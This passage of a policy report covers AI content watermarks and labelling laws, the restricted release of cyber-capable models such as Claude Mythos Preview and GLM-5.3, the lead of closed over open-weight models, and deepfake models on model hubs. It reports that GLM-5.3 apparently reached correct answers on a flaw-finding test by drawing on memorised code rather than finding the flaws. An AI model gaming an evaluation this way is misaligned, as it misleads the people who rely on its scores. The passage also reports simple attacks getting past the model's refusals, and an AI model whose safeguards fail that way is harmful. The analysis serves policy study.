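Unlike a watermark, signed metadata is stored separately from the picture's pixels. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The generator attaches a record to the file that names the tool and contains a hash of the picture, then signs the record with the company's private key. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key, and if somebody changes the picture, the hash no longer matches. Many websites remove the record because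 they discard metadata when they process an upload. Adobe and Microsoft attach such records to generated images, and OpenAI has done so since early 2024.

Fewer providers watermark text. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but had not released it. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use the service less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

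### What changes with twenty generators

Both text schemes add the watermark in the software that picks each token, which is separate from the weights. Whoever runs the weights chooses that software and can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues measured a negligible delay from SynthID-Text, so a third-party host could add it without slowing its service much, but its customers would gain nothing. Someone who self-hosts has even less reason to add it. The same goes for image models downloaded from hubs.

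*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists the "absence of enforceable AI content labeling" among the risks of open release.

More generators also mean more detectors, even if every company marks its output, because each company has its own key. A school that wants to check an essay has to run it through every detector. Suppose there are twenty independent detectors and each wrongly flags 1% of human work. The chance that at least one flags an honest essay is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In a class of 100 students who all wrote their own essays, about 18 would be wrongly flagged.

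The school could ask for stricter detectors. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.05% of human work, which for a green-list mark means raising the threshold from a z of 2.3 to 3.3. A text with 40% green tokens, at γ = 0.25, would then need about 90 tokens to reach the threshold instead of 45. For essays that is a tolerable price, but for social media posts it often isn't. (If the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the combined rate is lower than 18%.)

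Signed metadata scales better to many providers, because one program can check the signatures of any company that follows the standard. The program only needs an up-to-date list of trusted keys.

A missing mark also becomes less informative as fewer AI-made items carry one. Suppose half of all items on a platform are AI-made, detectors find 95% of the marks, and they never flag human work. If 90% of the AI items carry marks, detectors miss 14.5% of the AI items (10% have no mark and 4.5% have one that goes undetected). An item without a detected mark is then AI-made with a probability of 0.145/(1 + 0.145), or about 13%. If only half of the AI items carry marks, the probability rises to about 34%. If none do, it is 50%, the same as before the check.

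These figures rest on the assumption that the items' creators choose generators without considering watermarks. Forgers will prefer generators that don't add them, so a missing watermark is probably least informative for the items that worry people most.

### Marks inside open weights

Researchers have tried to put the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. One way is distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a watermarked one until it learns the same preference for green words. Another is to edit the weights directly, as GaussMark does by adding a little random noise to some of them and keeping the noise as a secret key. To check a text, its detector calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and tests whether the changes line up with the noise.

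Any such mark also has to survive the changes people ordinarily make to open models, which include compressing them to fit on cheaper hardware and fine-tuning them (training them further) on their own text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested five marks in the open-weight model Llama 2 7B by altering the model in common ways and having each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of passages that the detectors caught when set to flag 5% of unmarked text.

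| Mark | Unaltered | Compressed to 4 bits | Light fine-tuning, 500 steps | Full fine-tuning, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, distilled | 99% | 98% | 76% | 35% |
| Green list, distilled into selected weights | 99% | 99% | 72% | 34% |
| KTH (another sampling mark), distilled | 81% | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 99% | 94% | 24% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 97% | 86% | 48% |

Compression did almost no damage. Full fine-tuning on general web text ruined all five marks, and 9% is barely above the 5% expected by chance. The Unremovable mark depends on an extra component that prominent open models lack, so Gloaguen and colleagues do not count it as durable on current models. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less harm to marks in general text but weakened them in mathematical text. A company that adapts a model to its own field could therefore unintentionally lose the mark where it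 uses the model most.

In a separate experiment on the small model GPT-2, the researchers made the green-list mark more durable by distilling it with about 9 billion tokens, over two hundred times the usual 40 million. At a 1% false-positive rate this time, the detector still caught about 90% of passages after 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, compared with 74% for the usual recipe. After 2,500 steps it caught about 60%, compared with 47%.

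*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from a weak GaussMark and strengthens it by reinforcement learning. Training rewards the model for text that carries a strong mark and penalizes it for text that drifts away from good writing. On news text, this raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 79% to 96% for one model and from 71% to 98% for another, close to the 99% that SynthID reached on both. The mark faded about as fast as the older ones under further training, but more of it was left after 1,500 steps because it started out stronger.

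OpenStamp, from August 2026, builds the green lists into the model's last layer. The model's internal state selects a mixture from a fixed set of lists, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) report that the detector caught at least 99% of marked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. They then trained a marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, as most developers and many users do. The detector still caught all of the model's news-style text but only about 70% of its answers to instructions.

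In a less encouraging independent test, *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) fine-tuned two OpenStamp models for 500 steps. Detection fell from 95% to 29% on Llama 2 and from 85% to 12% on Mistral 7B, although the training did not change the layer containing the watermark. The test was strict, with passages of only 64 tokens and a threshold high enough that none of 500 unmarked passages per model crossed it. Text from the fine-tuned models still tended to score above unmarked text, so longer passages or a lower threshold would recover some of the loss.

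*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for models that divide their work among specialised subnetworks called experts. After 1,000 steps of further training, its detector caught 60% and 66% of passages from two such models, while detection of a distilled green-list watermark fell below 20% on both. Different tests used different models, passage lengths and detection thresholds, so their figures can't be used to rank the watermarks. But a detector that misses more than a third of a model's output after routine adaptation is still much less reliable than SynthID on a closed service.

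Detection also depends on the developer. OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original weights secret and runs the detector as a service, which rules out models whose unmarked weights are already public. If the developer stops running the detector, nobody else can check for the mark. A mark in open weights can show at most which model generated a text, while a closed provider that finds its own mark may also have a log linking the text to an account.

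### Three labelling laws

The European Union, California and China now all require some marking of AI content.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of generative systems, and deployers who publish deepfakes or certain texts | Makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users | Online services that generate content for the public, and platforms that spread it |
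| Hidden marks in | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video |
| Open models | No exemption for open-source systems | No exemption, and licences must preserve the mark | No separate rule for publishing weights |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that EU rules require providers to make their systems' output detectable by machine, and require deployers, who use the systems, to tell people about deepfakes and some texts. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* described a proposal to give providers already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a date that has now passed.

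The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other duties, but not from the duty to mark AI-generated output. That duty applies to systems, however, and a file of weights is arguably only a model. A company that builds a chat service on GLM-5.2 has a system and must mark its output. Someone who runs the same weights at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and so has no disclosure duty.

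A voluntary code, separate from the one on general-purpose models, explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board have since judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a draft that called for developers of models, as well as of finished systems, to build in marking. For content such as text, where neither watermarks nor metadata were reliable, that draft let providers keep logs or fingerprints of their output and check later whether a text matched. A customer who has negotiated zero data retention would presumably object to the logs. The final code is less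 prescriptive than the first draft in some respects, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

California's law requires large providers, defined by their number of monthly users, to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects it. It doesn't cover text. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. This could be effective against a business customer, but it would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. It is also unclear how to count the monthly users of a model that people run on their own machines. From 2027, an amendment forbids websites that offer models for download from knowingly offering systems that don't add the disclosures.

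China's measures require the most of platforms. Services must add both visible labels and hidden metadata. A platform then checks each upload and labels it as AI-made if it finds the metadata, as possibly AI-made if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-made if the platform only detects traces of generation. Platforms can therefore label content that has no metadata, although the last category relies on guesswork. A service may supply content without a visible label to a user who asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record for at least six months. The rules cover anyone in China who builds a public service on open weights, but they have little power over a host abroad.

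All three laws work best against companies with many users and a local office, most of which were already adding marks.

### What partial marking can still do

Supporters of watermarks reply that most people who make AI pictures use popular apps and don't want to hide that the pictures are AI-made, so marks from a few large companies would let platforms label most AI content automatically. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had in mind a use unrelated to deception, which is keeping synthetic text out of the training data for future models.

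The reply is right about ordinary users. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 AI-made pictures, 900 of them harmless and 100 meant to deceive. If 90% of the harmless pictures and 20% of the deceptive ones carry watermarks, and the detector finds 95% of watermarks, the platform labels about 770 harmless pictures and 19 deceptive ones. It 

misses 81 of the 100 deceptive pictures even though it labels nearly four-fifths of the total. The 90% and 20% figures are invented, but the gap between them should widen as generators that don't add watermarks improve, because forgers have the most reason to switch to them.

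Labels may even make the 81 deceptive pictures that got through more convincing, because viewers who see labels on most AI pictures may assume that a picture without one is real. A platform can reduce this risk by saying clearly that a missing label is not evidence either way. Schools and courts would be safer treating a detected watermark as evidence, after allowing for false positives, and drawing no conclusion from a missing one.

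News organisations can also mark what is real by signing their own photographs with the same kind of metadata. A signature is just as useful however many open generators exist. California's law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer something similar from 2028. Signing won't help a witness with an old phone, whose genuine photograph will look just like an unmarked fake.

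## Restricted release: from Claude Mythos Preview to the GLM-5.3 weights

A developer can keep a dangerous model off the market and give it only to people who will use it to defend systems, whereas identity checks, output classifiers, monitoring, logs and watermarks apply to models that customers can already use. Vetted access gives defenders a head start until somebody offers everyone a comparable model, which took less than five months for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

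### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had not trained the model on security work; according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice through 21 of the 41 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in the ExploitBench benchmark, and that the only other model to succeed did so on two, with the help of proprietary software.

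Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing access to the model instead of putting it on sale. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also gave members $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. It wanted members to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a model as good.

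Vetted access works like a know-your-customer check on organisations. The provider chooses organisations that maintain important software or protect important systems, and lets them use the model with fewer restrictions than the public would face. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can log what these organisations do and withdraw their access. In June, the US government's order forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that roughly 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, including infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security firms. A provider can check 100 organisations thoroughly, but a list that short leaves out most of the world's defenders.

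OpenAI also ran a vetted programme. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported in September that Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Even if members had used all $100 million in credits, they would have spent at most $10,000 in credits per flaw, a modest sum for a serious one. But the 10,000 figure counts flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until a developer has written a fix and users have installed it.

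The number is also hard to judge without knowing how many flaws remain. Suppose critical software contained 12,000 flaws that a model like Mythos Preview could find. Fixing 10,000 would leave a sixth of them for attackers. If there were 100,000 flaws, 90% would remain, and an attacker with an equally good model could easily find an unfixed one.

Some critics doubted that Anthropic was holding back anything special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that they pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In April, the UK's AISI saw jumps in both models that were among the largest since it began testing. In June, the security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. These comparisons weaken the claim that Glasswing members had a unique tool. They are weaker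 evidence about what attackers could do, because GPT-5.5 was also a closed model and OpenAI could still filter requests and ban accounts.

### Z.ai holds back its weights for two weeks

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately trained its model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company said the model was so good at this that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it.

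*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's Chinese name, lists organisations that helped test the model, including the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, a Tencent laboratory, and researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities. It says the tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. It describes more than 1,000 of them as medium to high risk, but Axios reports that over 1,000 were rated critical or high.

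Some of these flaws were in Windows, macOS, Android and the Linux kernel. Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation had all been using Mythos Preview since April. If Z.ai's count is right, four months of work by Glasswing's members had left many flaws for others to find. But Z.ai credits its GLM models in general, so some of the discoveries may be older than GLM-5.3. Some may also duplicate flaws Glasswing had already reported.

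A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Concordia was not a neutral observer, since it had written a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, but the delay was still a change in practice.

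Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

GLM-5.3's developer then published the weights under the MIT licence. The model has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes at half a byte each. That is too much for most home computers, but one well-equipped server can hold it. Kimi K3 needs about nine times as much space, so many more people can host GLM-5.3 themselves.

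OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded quickly to the announcement, publishing a warning on 17 August about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available. Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Both companies were also defending their own business models.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai published scores from two benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen also describe a timed test of building attacks. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. GLM-5.3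 had finished 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 after two hours and 53% as many after six, so the extra time helped it less.

The older Mythos Preview is the more relevant comparison for the head start, and GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with it. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57% for exploit development and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 put that model in between, at 32% on ExploitBench. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, so a gap of two or three points between its figure and CAISI's means little.

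In Anthropic's direct comparison, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Blanco (2026) repeats these figures in *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than half the time.

Both models failed in more than 85% of attempts, but repeated attempts make success much more likely. Someone with a 12% chance per attempt who tries ten times has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because the model will fail on some flaws every time. Someone who hosts GLM-5.3 can keep trying, paying only for computing, and no provider can close their account.

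At Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit too. As with CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, these results do not show which model has better refusal training, because Claude also had safeguards outside its weights.

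Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if governments and customers come to regard free models as dangerous. Its results still deserve a good deal of trust because parties with other interests reached similar ones. Z.ai itself claimed a score close to Mythos Preview's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a 17 September assessment cited by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

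The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

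Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This doesn't work on flaws that have been in the code from the beginning, which are the kind that attackers and defenders most want to find. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much. Z.ai's list of newly found flaws would be better evidence of GLM-5.3's ability if outsiders had checked it.

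### Measuring the lead

Lead time is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. Several groups have measured it, and their results range from three to ten months.

In its July study, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gave the network result less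 weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show whether the models could do as well against an alert company.

AISI's earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had found a lead of six to ten months. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for cybersecurity, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls within that range. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated a much shorter lead in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

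| Measured by | Open-weight model | Compared on | Lead of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best available | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
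| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | General benchmarks | About 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compared. A developer can lag by different amounts in general ability and hacking. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from December 2025 on overall ability, but with one from February 2026 on cyber. Long tasks also seem to show larger gaps than short ones. GLM-5.3 fits this pattern, since it nearly matched a model from April at building exploits, whereas Irregular compared its progress on long attacks with a series of closed models that began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

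The measured lead also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counted only those the public could use. A similar method would leave out Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale, and could make the lead look shorter. Glasswing members' preparation time began in April, regardless of public access.

The date of measurement can change the result even when no new closed model appears, because the lead grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes better weights. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks when it came out in June. If no better open-weight model had followed, the best one available in mid-October would have been about eight months behind. AISI avoids this problem by comparing release dates, but readers who compare its figure with one for a particular day may see a trend that isn't there.

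AISI warned in July that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated much of it within weeks. Its weights were published at the end of August, about 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. This figure is probably more useful to defenders for planning than any average lag, because it concerns the skill that led Anthropic to restrict its model.

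### October 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it "would be an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of abilities like the model's "could be severe". By September, anyone could download a model that was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Nathan Lambert, the advocate of open models who had played down distillation's part in Kimi K3, argued in an essay of 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. According to Blanco's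 summary of the essay, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then.

Lambert was right that people who predicted a disaster should have to say when they expect it. But a quiet September is weaker evidence about the danger in April than he suggested. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's members had spent over four months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If attackers had received the same ability in April, the defenders would have had no head start. The calm after GLM-5.3 could mean that the danger was always small, or that the head start had reduced it.

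A month is also a short time to see an effect. Attackers have to set up the model, find a flaw, build an attack around it and choose a victim, who may not notice for months. Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain most from private AI help with many ordinary tasks, because no single task holds most of them back. If so, the harm would appear as an increase in ordinary crime, which few people would connect with a particular model.

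A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people began to call "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained. Late in the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. On 25 October, Lambert (2026) asked in the podcast notes for *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether he and his co-host had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity.

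Five days later, Lambert (2026) gave a partial answer in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his earlier essay but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a security expert. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" more carefully and given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe. He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive and laborious change in how it works, though he still thought people would muddle through.

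The October events do not by themselves show that open models caused harm. A disclosure means that somebody has reported a flaw, often so that users can fix it. Defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview since April and with other closed models, and Z.ai's partners had themselves found more than 2,000. Disclosures would surge if these searches were finding flaws, but also if attackers were finding them and defenders were discovering the break-ins afterwards.

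The Binance incident is also weak evidence because, as Lambert notes, the cryptocurrency industry was suffering large thefts long before these models existed. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the firm Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but that attack took place before the GLM-5.3 weights were public. An open-source agent is also just software that directs a model, and that model may be closed.

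The clearest evidence about GLM-5.3 itself is a test in which Epoch AI used it to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited with Firefox, without the visitor clicking on anything. Lambert cites this to show how much an attacker still has to get right, since a criminal would have to put such a site online and bring victims to it. Those steps are real obstacles, but criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, whereas building the exploit used to require rare skill.

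Investigators could settle more of this if they found copies of GLM-5.3 on seized machines, or if attacks using previously unknown flaws rose sharply only after August. Even then they would miss many cases. For now, it is reasonable to believe that open-weight models have made some attacks easier, but not to blame them for all of Black October.

### Who gained from the delay

The value of a head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose that every 60 days, half of the machines still missing a fix install it. A fix published on 7 April would then have reached 81% of machines by the end of August, while one published on 14 August would have reached only 15%. Most of Glasswing's fixes must have come after 7 April, but Anthropic's restriction still probably protected more people than Z.ai's two-week delay, which made up only a tenth of the 143 days.

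Z.ai's delay let its partners test the model and gave software makers a warning. It does not seem to have produced refusals that could withstand an attacker, given what Anthropic and Irregular found afterwards. A delay of several months might have helped users more, but it would have put Z.ai at a disadvantage while its rivals released new models.

Glasswing's members gained the most from Anthropic's restriction. They could search their own code with a model that attackers lacked, and Anthropic paid for much of that use. Their customers also gained if they installed the updates. A hospital running software that its maker no longer supports gained nothing, since no fix was coming. Defenders outside Glasswing had to rely on other tools while access was restricted.

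The publication of GLM-5.3 was partly good news for those defenders. A small software company or a foreign government agency could now search its own systems for flaws with a strong model, without applying for access or risking that a provider's filter might block its requests, as had happened to Hugging Face in July. But attackers gained the same ability on the same day, and they need to find only one unfixed flaw.

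Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That is probably right about any one model in the long run. But a delay of a few months can be useful even if the capability eventually spreads, and in August Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits. By then, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview had lost most of its protective value, but its restriction on Mythos 5 still denied attackers a capability they could not get from a model they could download.

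## Model hubs as a control point: Hugging Face, altered models and sexual deepfakes

After a developer publishes a model's weights, people still have to download the files from somewhere. Many use a model hub, a website where anyone can upload models and search for other people's. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. A smaller hub, Civitai, is popular for image and video generators.

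A hub can refuse an upload, require documentation, remove a file or ban the person who uploaded it. It can also gate a download by making users accept conditions or ask for permission first. Once somebody has the file, the hub can't recall it or see how they use it. Its records might show that 300 accounts downloaded a model of a particular actress, but not whether anyone used it to make a sexual picture of her.

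### Image generators

Open models spread first in image generation. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the weights private. It filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, scanned the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter for explicit images that users could easily switch off.

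In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare the misuse of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, although its filters let some explicit content through. Versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images, especially once hobbyists had written software that needed only a few photographs of the victim. Open weights were probably not the only cause, since Stability AI had also trained its model on web images that included a good deal of pornography and some child abuse material.

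The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity whose blocklists OpenAI uses, searches for child abuse imagery online. Kamachee and colleagues quote its January 2026 finding that it discovered 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The videos often showed real, recognisable children. That is about 265 times as many, which suggests that the 2024 number was small. The figure doesn't show which models the offenders used.

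The evidence on that point is indirect. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video models and found that one family accounted for 62% of the results for explicit models on Civitai and a site that archives its files. They used explicit content in general as a stand-in for abuse, because laws and research ethics make it hard to study abuse directly.

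*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted deepfake variants, which are general image generators trained a little further to depict a real person. It found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many uploaders reported training a variant on as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a consumer computer could produce results in 15 minutes.

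The researchers then examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, and labelled the deepfakes by hand. About 96% of the deepfakes depicted women.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of which deepfakes | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux versions examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of which deepfakes | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

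Hawkins and colleagues worked from names, tags and descriptions, and did not generate any images. Their download counts measure demand for the files better than harm, because one download can lead to thousands of images or none. The study also could not include variants that people shared privately.

### Rules, removals and re-uploads

Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people on its site, but its rules did not clearly cover the models themselves. An uploader could therefore offer a model variant that depicts a real actress, as long as the sample pictures weren't suggestive. This may partly explain why deepfakes were more common on Civitai, but the two hubs also attract different users, and the researchers examined only one kind of Civitai file, the small add-ons that most deepfake makers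 use.

Civitai had more success with a rule it actively enforced. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. They also suggest banning prolific uploaders. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, but these were only about 3% of the total, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

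In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. It deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had already begun saving copies, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under generic names and built a separate website that showed what each file was for. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

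About a tenth of the deleted models were available again within months on Hugging Face, a bigger hub. The ban still made the rest harder to find, at least for a while, and a casual user searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found the re-uploaded ones either.

Hugging Face could probably have caught many of these copies automatically, because Civitai records a hash for every model. Hubs could share hashes of removed models, much as companies already share hashes of known abuse images. An uploader could avoid an exact match by altering the file, but would have to do this for thousands of models.

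The hubs would also have to agree on what to remove. Hawkins and colleagues thought that Hugging Face's policy probably already covered models of real people, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly mentioned them. Enforcement has been inconsistent even for clearer violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the hub that were explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which the company's policy forbids.

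Even if every large hub refused a file, people could still share it in private groups or on unmoderated sites. The Civitai archive that Kamachee and colleagues searched exists to evade moderation. Fewer people will look in such places than on a hub with 18 million users, so removing a file from a hub mostly affects people who would not make the effort to look elsewhere.

### Browser apps and the Grok scandal

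Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small apps that let people run a model in a web browser without installing anything. When a Space runs on Hugging Face's machines, the company is a third-party host as well as a hub, so it could filter or monitor what people do with the model.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Hugging Face apps, called Spaces, that produce images or video. Only 3% of the apps checked their output, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded. The researchers then tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing apps by asking them to undress an invented person, and seven did so after a single plain request.

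To find out what people wanted from such apps, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image editors, which logged each request and returned an error message. The apps were not advertised for sexual use, but 73% of the 1,081 different requests they collected in one week were sexual. Most of the sexual requests asked the app to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, and about 50 (6.7%) were attempts to make abuse imagery of a minor.

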